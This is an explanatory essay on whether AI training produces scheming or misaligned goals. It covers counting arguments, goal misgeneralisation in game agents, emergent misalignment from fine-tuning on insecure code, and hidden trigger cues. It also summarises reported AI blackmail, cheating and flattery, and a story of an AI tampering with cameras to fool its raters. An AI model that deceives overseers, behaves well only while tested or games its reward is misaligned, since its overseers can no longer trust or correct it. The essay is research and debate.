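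There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, programs that are 20 bits long. If one behaviour requires 5 particular bits and ignores the rest, the other 15 can take any values, so 2^15 = 32,768 programs produce it. A more complicated behaviour that requires 12 particular bits leaves only 8 free, so 2^8 = 256 programs produce it. A program picked at random is therefore 128 times as likely to show the simpler behaviour. This is the same as halving a behaviour's weight for every extra bit in its *description length*, the number of bits needed to specify it.

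The number of behaviours still matters when we count programs, but each behaviour counts for less if it is complicated. A hundred behaviours of the 12-bit kind would together fill 25,600 programs, still fewer than the simple one fills. Two hundred would fill 51,200, which is more than the simple one.

This explains the addition example. A program that memorises the 992 training problems has to store 992 answers. Each answer takes about 14 bits, because there are 19,999 possibilities, so the answers alone take about 14,000 bits. The program can do anything on the other problems, which is why there are so many overfitting functions. But under the new way of counting, all of those functions share the programs that contain the stored answers, which are at most about one in 2^14,000 of the total. If a program that really adds takes, say, 1,000 bits, then such programs are one in 2^1,000 of the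 total and outnumber all the memorising programs together by at least 2^13,000 to one.

So a counting argument can predict that networks generalise, provided it counts programs. This is a serious problem for the parody as an argument against all counting. The parody does succeed against the version that counts functions, which Belrose said was the natural reading of the argument as people had usually presented it.

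Belrose also objected that a trained network isn't a random string of bits, and she saw no reason why results about random programs should carry over to gradient descent. Hubinger agreed that his calculation used a simplified stand-in. He thought that ideally one would count settings of a network's parameters, but that nobody understood those well enough to do it properly. That leaves a large gap in the case for schemers. The old method at least made clear why schemers might be more numerous, since they can have so many different goals. But the claim that more parameter settings produce schemers than non-schemers is about how networks work, and it could easily be false.

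### Whether simplicity favours schemers

If description length matters, the next question is whether schemers have short descriptions. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argued in a later discussion of the essay that simplicity and counting are two views of the same thing. The list of possible goals that starts with aardvarks and abacuses is much longer than the list that contains only helpfulness. The same difference shows up in description length, because "the goal is" is a shorter instruction than "the goal is helpfulness". An AI built from the shorter instruction would take its goal from whatever random data came next.

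In the 20-bit example, suppose the machinery that pursues a stored goal takes 10 bits and the goal itself takes another 8. That leaves 2 bits, so each of the 256 possible goals fills 4 programs. Helpfulness gets 4 programs and the other goals get 1,020, so its share is 1 in 256. Comparing lengths gives the same ratio, because leaving the goal open saves 8 bits, and 2^8 is 256.

The other 255 goals are plausible only if an AI with one of them would also do well in training. Byrnes thought a sufficiently capable AI would, because the best way to achieve almost any goal is to give the right answers during training and wait. He accepted that this kind of scheming was far beyond simple game-playing systems, and he wasn't sure it was a good way to think about the best language models either. He agreed that counting arguments provide negligible evidence for disaster if one has other reasons to think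 an AI can't or won't scheme.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that helpfulness has to be stored in a goal slot. Suppose another design is helpful by habit, has no stored goal, and requires 9 particular bits. Then 2^11 = 2,048 programs would have that design, about twice as many as all the schemers. The example doesn't determine whether such a design would need 9 bits or 15, so the argument between goal realists and goal reductionists arises again here.

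Carlsmith examined the simplicity argument in detail and gave it less weight than Byrnes did. One difficulty is that description length depends on the language, so a program that is short in one programming language can be long in another. Another difficulty is that people sometimes use "simple" to mean "likely". For example, "the murderer is a man" is more likely than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", but calling the first statement simpler doesn't add a reason to believe it.

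Carlsmith preferred to ask how many parameters a network would save by having a schemer's goal. Honesty is a more complicated idea than, say, hydrogen, but a schemer has to understand honesty anyway to imitate an honest model in training. The saving therefore comes only from needing fewer extra parameters to turn an idea the model already has into its goal. If a model had 2^50 ideas, it could give each one an address 50 bits long. Choosing the idea with the shortest address might then save about 50 parameters at most. In a model with a trillion parameters, that is one twenty-billionth of the total, so Carlsmith thought the advantage was probably tiny.

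Although 50 bits are a tiny share of the model's capacity, they make a goal about 10^15 times less likely if each extra bit halves its probability, as in the 20-bit example. Whether the share or the number of bits matters depends on why training favours simplicity. If it does so only because a simpler goal frees parameters for other work, 50 parameters in a trillion should make hardly any difference. If gradient descent is strongly biased towards short descriptions regardless of any effect on the score, the difference could be enormous.

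Carlsmith also noted that if this preference were very strong, training should produce a schemer with the simplest possible long-term goal, whatever the training was about. A model trained only to collect gold coins might end up wanting as much hydrogen as possible. Carlsmith was sceptical of such predictions. Most people who worry about scheming expect goals with some connection to training, such as wanting gold for ever. But if training makes some goals easier to acquire because they were important during training, it also helps the goal that the developers intended.

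However, a schemer has to work out when to behave well and when to stop, which takes extra computation and perhaps extra parameters. Byrnes agreed that this counts against schemers but thought the effect might be extremely small. Belrose and Pope thought that several known tendencies of neural networks make scheming unlikely. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it is no longer in a test. Such tendencies are examples of *inductive bias*, and researchers can measure some of them directly.

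### What the count contributes

A reviewer who later returned to the essay reasonably asked whether counting goals still matters once each goal has a weight. Most lottery tickets lose, so yours probably will too, but this follows only because every ticket has the same chance. A learner with good evidence can find a small target in a large space. The reviewer gave the example of a bent coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 throws. Its true chance of heads could take infinitely many values, and nearly all of them are wrong, but one can still be confident that the right value is close to 0.6.

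Another participant answered that one multiplies the number of possibilities by their relative probabilities. This participant said that everyone had always needed a measure, and that the real claim is that under every reasonable measure, training leads to goals that differ from what people want. The participant thought that most solutions that are both simple and successful in training would generalise in some unwanted way.

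The reviewer wasn't satisfied, because the same reasoning seems to apply to systems that work. An image classifier or speech program could do well in training and then fail in countless ways, yet both work well enough for companies to sell them. Chatbots follow instructions in languages that their instruction training didn't include. In one experiment, a game-playing system learned the wrong goal, and adding a small amount of more varied training fixed the problem.

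This is a strong objection to the general claim that developers never get what they train for. It has less force against the argument about schemers, because a schemer's failures are harder to see. When an image classifier confuses dogs with wolves, its makers notice and collect more pictures, but if a schemer gives every answer its makers want, they have nothing to correct. This difficulty arises only with models that are already able to scheme and have a reason to, however, and it doesn't explain how training would produce such a model.

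The counting argument survives only as a *prior*, a starting probability that one should revise as evidence comes in. If friendliness needs specific information and nothing is known about where that information would come from, it is reasonable to start out worried, though people disagree about how worried. The strict argument gives a high probability of schemers only if training picks at random, which neither Carlsmith nor his critics believe. Barnett thought the hazy argument was weak evidence for scheming, but he rejected the phrase "no evidence" and thought it far too early for a figure as low as 0.1%.

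Evidence can overturn even a very pessimistic prior. Suppose someone starts with odds of 1,000 to one that a model is a schemer, then observes something that is 10,000 times as likely if the model is not one. The odds are now ten to one that the model is not a schemer. But good behaviour in training can't be that observation, since a capable schemer would behave well too. More useful evidence would come from how models develop before they can scheme, what goes on inside them, or how they act when they can't tell that anyone is testing them.

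Such evidence could also make the situation look worse than the prior. Barnett thought the most plausible route to scheming was that the data and scores developers use might reward models that deceive people over models that are honest. Gradient descent would then favour deception directly, however rare deceptive goals were among all possible goals.

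## Which goals training produces

Researchers can partly test Premise 4 by training an AI and watching what it pursues. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and earns a reward by getting past enemies and obstacles to a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged enemies competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

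They called this *goal misgeneralisation*, which means that an agent in a new situation competently pursues an unintended goal that fitted its training data. Going right and getting the coin earned the same reward in training, so the reward did not favour the coin. An agent that keeps its skills but has the wrong goal can do much more harm than one that fails because it forgot how to jump.

A later paper on the same game, *CoinRun* (2023), measured how little the coin mattered. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of new levels, but a program that picked randomly among three kinds of rightward move got it in about 55.5%, because anything that keeps running right will hit a lot of coins by accident.

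Langosco and colleagues also tested whether their agent's goal was to go right or to reach the wall. When they let it pass through the end wall, it kept running right all 114 times it got there. But the system's critic, which predicts future reward and guides the training of the part that chooses moves, predicted the most reward just in front of the wall. So one training run produced two different wrong targets in the same system, which fits Belrose and Pope's doubt that a trained network stores a single goal in one place.

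Other games gave similar results. In one, suggested by Matthew Barnett, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training. When the researchers reversed this ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It sometimes tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only displayed the keys it already had.

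### A cheap fix and its limits

Langosco and colleagues fixed much of the problem with the coin by placing it randomly in just 2% of the training levels. The agent then pursued it far more reliably, and more variety helped further. A separate paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough to make an agent go for coins anywhere. An agent in a maze game needed more variety. It had learned to head for the top right corner, where the cheese had always been, and it kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large area.

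These results count against the idea that training almost never produces the intended goal. However, the researchers knew which two goals the agent might confuse, and they could easily make levels that separated them. Separating being honest from seeming honest to the people who score the answers is harder, because the two goals lead to different answers only when the scorers make a mistake, and then the answer that only seems honest gets the higher score.

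Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn a substitute for the intended goal when the substitute was easier to learn, for example because it relied on simpler features or earned rewards more often. When two goals earn the same reward, which one the agent learns depends on the training method's inductive bias, its tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well.

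### Measuring what training favours

One way to measure inductive bias is to train many networks on the same examples and count the solutions they reach. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, did this with small networks that sorted things such as film reviews or images of handwritten digits into two classes. ("SGD" is stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent.) For each experiment, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks, each from new random parameters, and stopped training each one when it got every training example right. They counted two networks as the same solution if both gave the same labels to a set of new examples.

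They wanted to compare these counts with how often each solution would turn up without gradient descent. One way to find out would be to fill a network with random parameters repeatedly, keeping only the networks that get all the training examples right. This would take far too long for a real network, so they used a mathematical approximation to estimate the frequencies.

Under random sampling, the probabilities of different solutions varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and a tiny set of simple, accurate solutions was far more likely than the rest. Gradient descent mostly found solutions from that set. Mingard and colleagues concluded that networks generalise well mainly because far more parameter settings produce simple functions than complicated ones, and that gradient descent adds a smaller bias. The choice of training algorithm and its settings made slight but measurable differences.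 *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) had already reported similar evidence from a simpler task.

In the dispute over counting, Hubinger thought that one should ideally count parameter settings, and Belrose doubted that results about random programs would carry over to gradient descent. For these small tasks, counting parameter settings predicts the results of gradient descent rather well. Counting functions would predict them very badly, as it did for the network that learned to add.

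Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measured the space around a single trained network. Their method works roughly as follows:

1. Start from the trained network's parameters and choose a random direction.
2. Move in that direction until the network's outputs differ from the original ones by more than a small, fixed amount.
3. Repeat this in many directions, and use the distances to estimate the size of the region where the network behaves almost the same.
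4. Work out how likely the random parameters that training starts from would be to fall in that region.

Scherlis and Belrose put this probability at about one in 10^360,000,000 for Pythia 31M, a very small language model. Such figures are rough because increasing the radius of a ball by 1% in a million-dimensional space multiplies its volume by about 10^4,321. Scherlis and Belrose calculated that the simplest version of their method gives answers millions of orders of magnitude too low. They improved the method, but said it was still unclear how close their estimates were to the truth.

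Comparisons between networks may be more informative than the figures themselves. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image classifier normally and another to do well in training but badly on new images, much like the bad networks in the experiment Belrose and Pope had cited. The bad classifier occupied a smaller region of parameter space, which fits the idea that training tends to find solutions that occupy larger regions.

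Neither method has measured a goal yet. Mingard and colleagues grouped networks by their answers, which would put a schemer and an honest model together if they answered every test question the same way. Scherlis and Belrose hope that estimates like theirs could eventually help detect scheming, but they haven't shown this. Companies also begin the final stages of training a chatbot with a network that has already learned to predict enormous amounts of human writing, rather than with random parameters, so what matters is which goals are easy to reach from that network.

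### Bad code and bad character

Some of the best evidence about which goals training produces comes from *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 programming requests with answers. Each answer contained a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and the answer didn't mention. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

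The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to eight questions the researchers had selected for their interesting results. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions the researchers had chosen in advance. The lower figure better reflects how the model usually behaved, but it is still surprising for a model fine-tuned only on code.

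Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. Neither produced the effect, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause it. The affected model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would slip a security flaw into an unsuspecting person's program.

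At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got similar results by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Reinforcement learning with a scoring program that rewarded wrong answers also produced broad misalignment, even though a single score carries far less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues took this to suggest that such misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

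Training on insecure code does not make every model broadly misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each of twelve open models on insecure code twice, and only two models became broadly misaligned both times. Each of those two had more than 200 billion parameters. One of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, was given a sentence to complete about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. The version trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code wrote about confronting the person with a gun and making them beg for their life.

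The link with size is worrying if it holds for future models, but it is based on a small number of models. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models usually learned the coding task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping training early would have prevented it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill.

### Why the broad lesson is easier

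It is puzzling that training a model on insecure code can make it behave badly on other tasks, because it could get the same training score by writing insecure code and otherwise staying as it was. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues investigated why this doesn't happen. To get a model that gave bad advice on only one subject, they had to add a penalty for changing its behaviour on others. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that when they compared this narrow solution with the general one, the general one was much easier to reach by measures of efficiency and stability. Efficiency is how well a model fits the bad examples for a given amount of change to its parameters, and stability is how well it keeps fitting them when those parameters are slightly disturbed.

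A rough explanation is that "give harmful answers" is a shorter description than "give harmful answers about medicine, and stay helpful about everything else". A model that already understands harmfulness in general needs only a small change to give harmful answers on every subject, but it must learn an additional restriction to give them only about medicine.

Zhang and colleagues varied how fast a model learned over the course of training on risky financial advice, to see whether any run could fit the advice equally well while becoming less broadly misaligned. They found no meaningful exception, but they tried a limited set of training schedules, so this is only weak evidence that none exists. It also isn't clear how the efficiency result fits with Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that misalignment appears late. If the broad solution is easier, one might expect it to appear first. Perhaps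 a model can learn most of the task in a narrow way, and becomes broadly misaligned only as further training produces the last improvements in its score.

How well a model first learned to behave may also matter. In an artificial set of tasks, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that the effects of bad training spread further from tasks the well-behaved model had mastered than from those it had learned less reliably. Schreiber and Goldstein similarly found that models that started out better behaved deteriorated more.

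Lost safety training can't fully explain this, because Wang and colleagues got broad misalignment from a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Before they fine-tuned it on bad examples, that version answered harmful requests but showed no general malice.

### How close the villains are

Wang and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks this activity into separate features, some of which people can interpret. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after bad training and tested the effect of strengthening or weakening each one. One feature seemed to represent a toxic character. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Some reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, produced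 reasoning that mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona.

The researchers had built the tool from the kind of text GPT-4o learned from before it became an assistant, so it is likely that the model could already represent toxic characters and that the bad examples mainly made one of them more prominent. It therefore seems that a small change to a trained assistant's parameters can bring out unfriendly dispositions.

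Misalignment may also take little training to reverse. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress it in a model trained on insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on bad financial advice and then on good advice, and it seemed to recover after only about 40 examples. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. Their experiments used a single, fairly small model, so they don't refute Wang and colleagues' result, but they suggest that a change in a model's style can be mistaken for a change in its character.

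A model that seems to have recovered may still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembles its harmful training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes containing poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. But when they changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. They also trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the usual test, but 25% of the time when it had to put its answers in a code template. Some models still gave misaligned answers in response to cues like these after training on 10,000 good examples.

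These experiments bear on premise 4. Hostile goals are rare among all possible goals, but human writing contains many villains, and a model that has learned from it can play one after very little training. Human writing also contains many decent people, and some studies find that good conduct can spread from narrow training too. The goals such a model is likely to acquire are therefore mostly those of humanlike characters, both good and bad. Compared with picking goals at random, training seems less likely to produce a paperclip maximiser but more likely to produce a malicious character.

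Betley, Wang and their colleagues deliberately made these models misbehave, so the rates don't indicate how often ordinary training goes wrong. They are better evidence about what happens when bad examples get into the training data or a score mistakenly rewards bad conduct.

### Predicting motives from rewards

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research has proposed a *behavioural selection model* for predicting an AI's motives. It treats an AI as a collection of possible motives that influence its behaviour to different degrees. Training gives a motive more influence if the behaviour it causes scores well. To predict the result, one needs to know which motives the AI is likely to start with and, for each, how well the resulting behaviour would score.

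A simplified version of the coin experiment shows how this could work. Suppose "go right" starts with 90% of the influence over the agent and "get the coin" with 10%. Each round of training multiplies each motive's influence by its average score, then rescales the two to total 100%. If the coin is always at the far right, both motives score 1 and the split never changes. If the coin is somewhere else in 2% of levels, and an agent that just goes right misses it in half of those, "go right" averages 0.99. After 1,000 rounds, its influence relative to "get the coin" has shrunk by a factor of about 23,000, leaving it with around 0.04% of the total.

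Gradient descent doesn't actually do this calculation, but the example suggests why a few unusual levels made such a difference. The same arithmetic can work against the developers. If an honest chatbot scores 1% lower than one that tells people what they want to hear, and training goes on for long enough, honesty loses nearly all its influence, even if it was much easier to learn.

On this model, several kinds of motive could do very well in training:

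- The AI might want a high score, or something closely connected with getting one.
- It might be a schemer.
- It might have a mixture of ordinary motives, such as helpfulness and a liking for tidy answers, that happens to produce high-scoring behaviour.

If all of these motives score equally well, selection doesn't favor any of them, and the result depends on which are easy for training to find. The model therefore doesn't remove the need to measure inductive bias. It is mainly useful for showing developers where a flawed score would reward the wrong motive. They can correct such flaws without knowing much about goal space.

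### The argument from evolution

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. It claims that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". According to *IABIED Book Review*, a forum discussion of the book, this conclusion depends on human values being a tiny part of the range of possible values and on training being an unreliable way to give an AI those values.

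The book supports its view of training with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection gave people drives that usually led to descendants, but people can now satisfy those drives through sex with contraception and food with calorie-free sweeteners. By this analogy, gradient descent will give an AI drives that just happened to accompany high scores in training, and a superintelligent AI will find new ways to satisfy them.

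Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, replied that evolution is a poor comparison for AI training. Evolution can change only the genome, which contains very little information compared with a brain and nothing of what a person learns in life. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter in the network that does the thinking, so they thought it was more like learning in a human brain. A child who grows up in a culture where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral will fairly predictably come to think so too.

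This is a good reason to expect gradient descent to be more precise than evolution, but it doesn't guarantee that training will produce the intended goal. Gradient descent had direct access to every parameter in the CoinRun agent, and the agent still learned to move right. But the agent had seen coins in only one place, whereas the child has heard moral views in many situations, often with reasons. A chatbot's training is more like the child's upbringing in this respect. How well a goal carries over to new situations seems to depend more on how varied the training is than on whether the process resembles evolution.

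Yudkowsky and Soares also cited real cases of AI misconduct as evidence of "alien drives", including models that resorted to blackmail in tests, cheated on programming tasks or flattered users excessively, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answered that all of this behaviour is recognisably human, and that it is rare. Research on emergent misalignment tends to support the first point, since the misbehaving models resembled stock villains more than anything alien. But one reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay objected that an AI doesn't need alien preferences to be dangerous, since a superintelligent human with selfish preferences might be disastrous for everybody else.

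### Whether good behaviour is evidence

Barnett and colleagues mainly objected that nothing seems to count as evidence against the theory in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Millions of people use chatbots every day in situations that their training didn't cover, and the chatbots rarely if ever plot against anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this weak evidence, because developers trained the models repeatedly until they acted friendly. Barnett and colleagues thought one could explain away anyone's good behaviour in the same way. A co-worker who brings home-made biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody would take that idea seriously without specific evidence.

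The comparison with colleagues omits how much we already know about them. They share our biology and rarely poison people, and nobody made them by selecting for the appearance of kindness. Even so, the demand for predictions is fair. Another reader replied that some dangerous behaviour can't appear until AIs are much more capable. That may be true, but it also limits what the book's supporters can claim. If today's models are too weak or too different from a superintelligence for their good behaviour to be much evidence about it, the same is true of their bad behaviour.

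The two sides also disagree about whether developers will be able to learn from mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares say that alignment has to work the first time an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AIs can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and compare them to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but couldn't take over the world. A gradual transition would give developers more chances to fix faults they can see, but it would help much less with an AI that behaves well only until it is strong enough that it no longer has to.

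### Why current models may be the easy case

Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, which makes Claude, agrees with the critics about current models but is much more worried about future ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". He says that if he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what a typical human would, it would be close, but he would probably pick Claude.

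At the beginning of 2024, Hubinger described three ways training might produce a catastrophically misaligned AI. He gave a 5–10% probability that learning to predict text would be enough to cause this in sufficiently large models. He has since lowered this to 1–5%, because larger models have continued to act as predictors rather than as agents with goals of their own.

Hubinger put the chance that reinforcement learning would accidentally select a misaligned character at 10–15%. This has already happened on a small scale, for example when models that learned to cheat on their training tasks went on to misbehave in other ways. Hubinger regards these as easy cases because the models' bad reasoning is plainly visible. He expects that to change as models improve. A weak model imitates a superintelligent AI poorly, so training favours simpler characters, such as robots from science fiction. A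 stronger model can imitate a superintelligence well enough to score highly, and a misaligned superintelligence would hide its intentions better than those simpler characters.

Hubinger's largest figure, 20–25%, was for training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. AIs that can carry out such tasks would be very valuable, so companies will train for them.
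2. The tasks reward acquiring resources and influence, and a lot of this training will produce agents that pursue long-term goals consistently.
3. Most agents with long-term goals have a reason to behave well in training, so that they can keep those goals.
4. Once an agent does this, its score no longer depends on its goal, so the goal could be almost anything.

Step 3 repeats the argument about schemers and adds an explanation of how they might arise. Its weak point is the move from a helpful character to an agent with an unrelated goal. A model that is already helpful and honest might become a helpful and honest manager as it learns to run a business. Hubinger answers that a small amount of reinforcement learning mostly brings out a character the model already has, but enough of it could create a new kind of agent. The behavioural selection model suggests this would be most likely when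 honest behaviour lowers the training score. If refusing to cheat a supplier costs a simulated business 1% of its profits, and the score counts only profits, training will steadily weaken the motive to refuse.

When he wrote the essay, Hubinger thought developers had done too little training of this kind to test his prediction. The good behaviour of current models is therefore compatible both with his view and with the view that good character would survive the training. The two views imply different behaviour in models that have had much more practice at long tasks, so evidence could eventually favour one of them.

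### Two decisions in September 2026

Recent decisions by AI companies give mixed evidence about which goals training produces. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and rated its risk from misalignment as low in the system card, a document that reports the company's tests of the model. In the same month OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests.

Anthropic's rating is some evidence that present methods can produce a capable model that is safe enough to release, although the company is judging its own product. The rating covers the risk from one model at its present level of ability, so it doesn't rule out the kind of failure Hubinger expects from later models. OpenAI's decision is evidence that a leading company can still train a model whose conduct it considers unacceptable, even when trying not to. Testing did find the problem before the public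 release, but tests give less reassurance about problems that appear only in special circumstances. The model with the fish recipes, for example, passed every ordinary question and failed when someone mentioned a fishing trip.

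## Learning from failures

The agent that ran past the coin is a *failure case*, an instance of an AI acting against its designers' intent. One case is enough to show that a design doesn't always work, but researchers can learn more from it if other failures share its cause.

### Imagining failures before they happen

Security experts habitually ask how someone could make a system go wrong. Bruce Schneier calls this the *security mindset* and gives the example of a toy ant farm that came without ants. Buyers filled in a card with their address, and the company posted them a tube of live ants. Schneier's friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send them to any address written on the card.

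Yudkowsky wants AI researchers to adopt the security mindset, which he distinguishes from ordinary paranoia, which only blocks attacks people have already thought of. Suppose a programmer worries that a thief will steal a website's file of passwords. Encrypting the file helps until the thief steals the key too. A better design stores only a scrambled version of each password, which the website can check but a thief can't easily turn back into the original. The programmer then no longer has to assume that the file is safe.

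In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a way of doing AI research by imagining failures. He wanted to prevent what he called egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. His method is a loop:

1. Propose a way to train a useful AI.
2. Look for a plausible story in which this training produces an egregiously misaligned AI, or one too weak to compete with less careful rivals.
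3. Add detail to the story to see whether it contradicts itself or anything known about the world.
4. If the story survives, change the proposal or replace it, and start again.

His simplest example is an AI that sees through cameras, acts through motors, and learns from human feedback. One model learns to predict what the cameras will show after any series of actions. People watch some of the predicted videos and rate them, and another model learns to predict their ratings. The AI then searches for the plan whose video would get the highest rating.

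In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than the people who rate the videos. Some of its plans would gain influence in ways that it can predict but the raters wouldn't recognise on a screen. It could use that influence to tamper with the cameras and show the raters a wonderful scene, whatever was really happening. The search would pick such a plan over the best honest one if the faked scene scored 10 out of 10 and the honest plan scored 8.

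An obvious fix is to give the raters AI assistants that point out consequences they have missed. Christiano then described a scenario in which this fails too. The AI's model of the world might be too complicated to divide into pieces that an assistant could check. It might also make useful predictions about events off camera, such as what a distant computer is doing. People would have to use these predictions to keep up with their competitors, but they couldn't tell whether the off-camera events included an attack on the cameras.

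He next considered training that searches only for models people can understand. In his story, the search settles on a description of the world as a mass of atoms. This is enough to predict the videos, so training doesn't push the model to include facts about people or tampering. On closer inspection, he found this story impossible, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. But he thought a more complicated version would probably avoid this problem.

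This way of working is fast, since finding one story in which a proposal fails is often easier than working out how it would usually behave. It might also produce methods that stay safe however neural networks develop. Christiano guessed there was a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy for which nobody could tell a plausible story of egregious misalignment. He hoped that if the search failed, the stories would at least combine into an explanation of why the problem is so hard.

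Many people find the stories unrealistic. A trained network is unlikely to simulate the world atom by atom, so a proposal that fails in such a story might still work in practice. Christiano replied that complicated minds will still do many of the things that the simple minds in his stories do, such as logical deduction. He doubted that a technique that fails on simple reasoning would succeed on complicated reasoning. That is a fair defence of a method meant to cover the worst case. But under this method a far-fetched story can rule out a proposal just as a likely one can, so a long list of failure stories is little help in estimating how likely failure is.

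It is also hard to judge which stories are plausible. Nobody can write down every detail of a story about the world, the way a computer scientist can write down the exact map that makes a route-finding program slow. Christiano treated a story as plausible until someone showed that it wasn't. He pointed out that modern cryptography started with loose stories about how someone might learn a secret, which researchers gradually turned into exact definitions. Even now, a proof that a system is secure usually leaves out some possible attacks. Christiano expected that even a very good idea on paper would still need far more practical work than theory.

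Christiano's readers also argued about his suggestion that egregious misalignment would be strange. One critic said it is the default result of optimising for almost anything. Another reader made much the same point about bridges as Carlsmith did about car factories. Someone replied that engineers know how to design a bridge that stands up, but nobody can yet do this for a very capable AI. Christiano compared misalignment to insecure software, which is common but comes from avoidable mistakes. If this comparison is right, the rarity of friendly designs is a poor guide to how hard it is to reach one by finding and removing mistakes.

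### Collecting cases

A large collection of failures might show which causes are common. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, sorted the ways an AI could become dangerous by what caused the problem and whether it arose before or after release. This gives eight groups, and the examples here are all his:

| Cause | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Someone's deliberate act | A programmer sabotages the software | A hacker reverses a sign in the goal of an AI for curing cancer, so it tries to cause cancer |
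| A mistake | Designers give parts of the goal the wrong weights | The AI mishears a spoken command |
| The surroundings | People run an AI that they found in a signal from space | A cosmic ray flips the one bit that makes the AI friendly |
| The AI itself | An AI that improves itself develops its own goals | An AI passes every test for years while it waits to take over |

Yampolskiy thought researchers paid too much attention to mistakes and too little to malicious designers, who can build in every other kind of flaw on purpose. But most of his cases are imagined, so sorting them can't show which are common. Sorting failures by origin also isn't always the best way to find a remedy. The hacker and the cosmic ray are in different groups, but both do damage by changing a single symbol. A design in which no single symbol decides whether the AI is friendly would protect against both.

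Researchers at Google DeepMind have kept a public list of real cases of *specification gaming*, in which an AI does what its score rewards without doing what its designers meant the score to measure. In one case, a simulated robot was supposed to put a red block on top of a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's underside, so it turned the red block upside down and left it on the table. The systems that circle endlessly for points in a video game failed in the same way.

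The agent in the coin game failed for a different reason. Its reward was correct, but its training levels were too alike. A developer who confused the two causes would try the wrong fix. More varied training wouldn't have helped the block-stacking robot if turning the block over still earned the reward, and changing the coin agent's reward wouldn't have helped either.

The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, collects reports of harm from AI systems in use. It follows the example of fields such as aviation, where formal reports of accidents and near accidents help investigators find causes. However, many reports about AI come from the news, and journalists seldom have access to a system's training data or internal records. The database is therefore better at showing what kinds of harm occur than at explaining them. It also can't show how often a system fails unless someone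 knows how often people use it. No such database can include misconduct that an AI successfully hides.

People who collect AI failures also need to decide which cases are convincing. In *Misalignment Bounty*, Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues (2025) asked the public for clear, reproducible examples of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. They received 295 entries and gave awards to nine, or about 3%. The small share suggests that strange stories about AI are much easier to submit than cases researchers can learn from, though the other entries weren't necessarily false.

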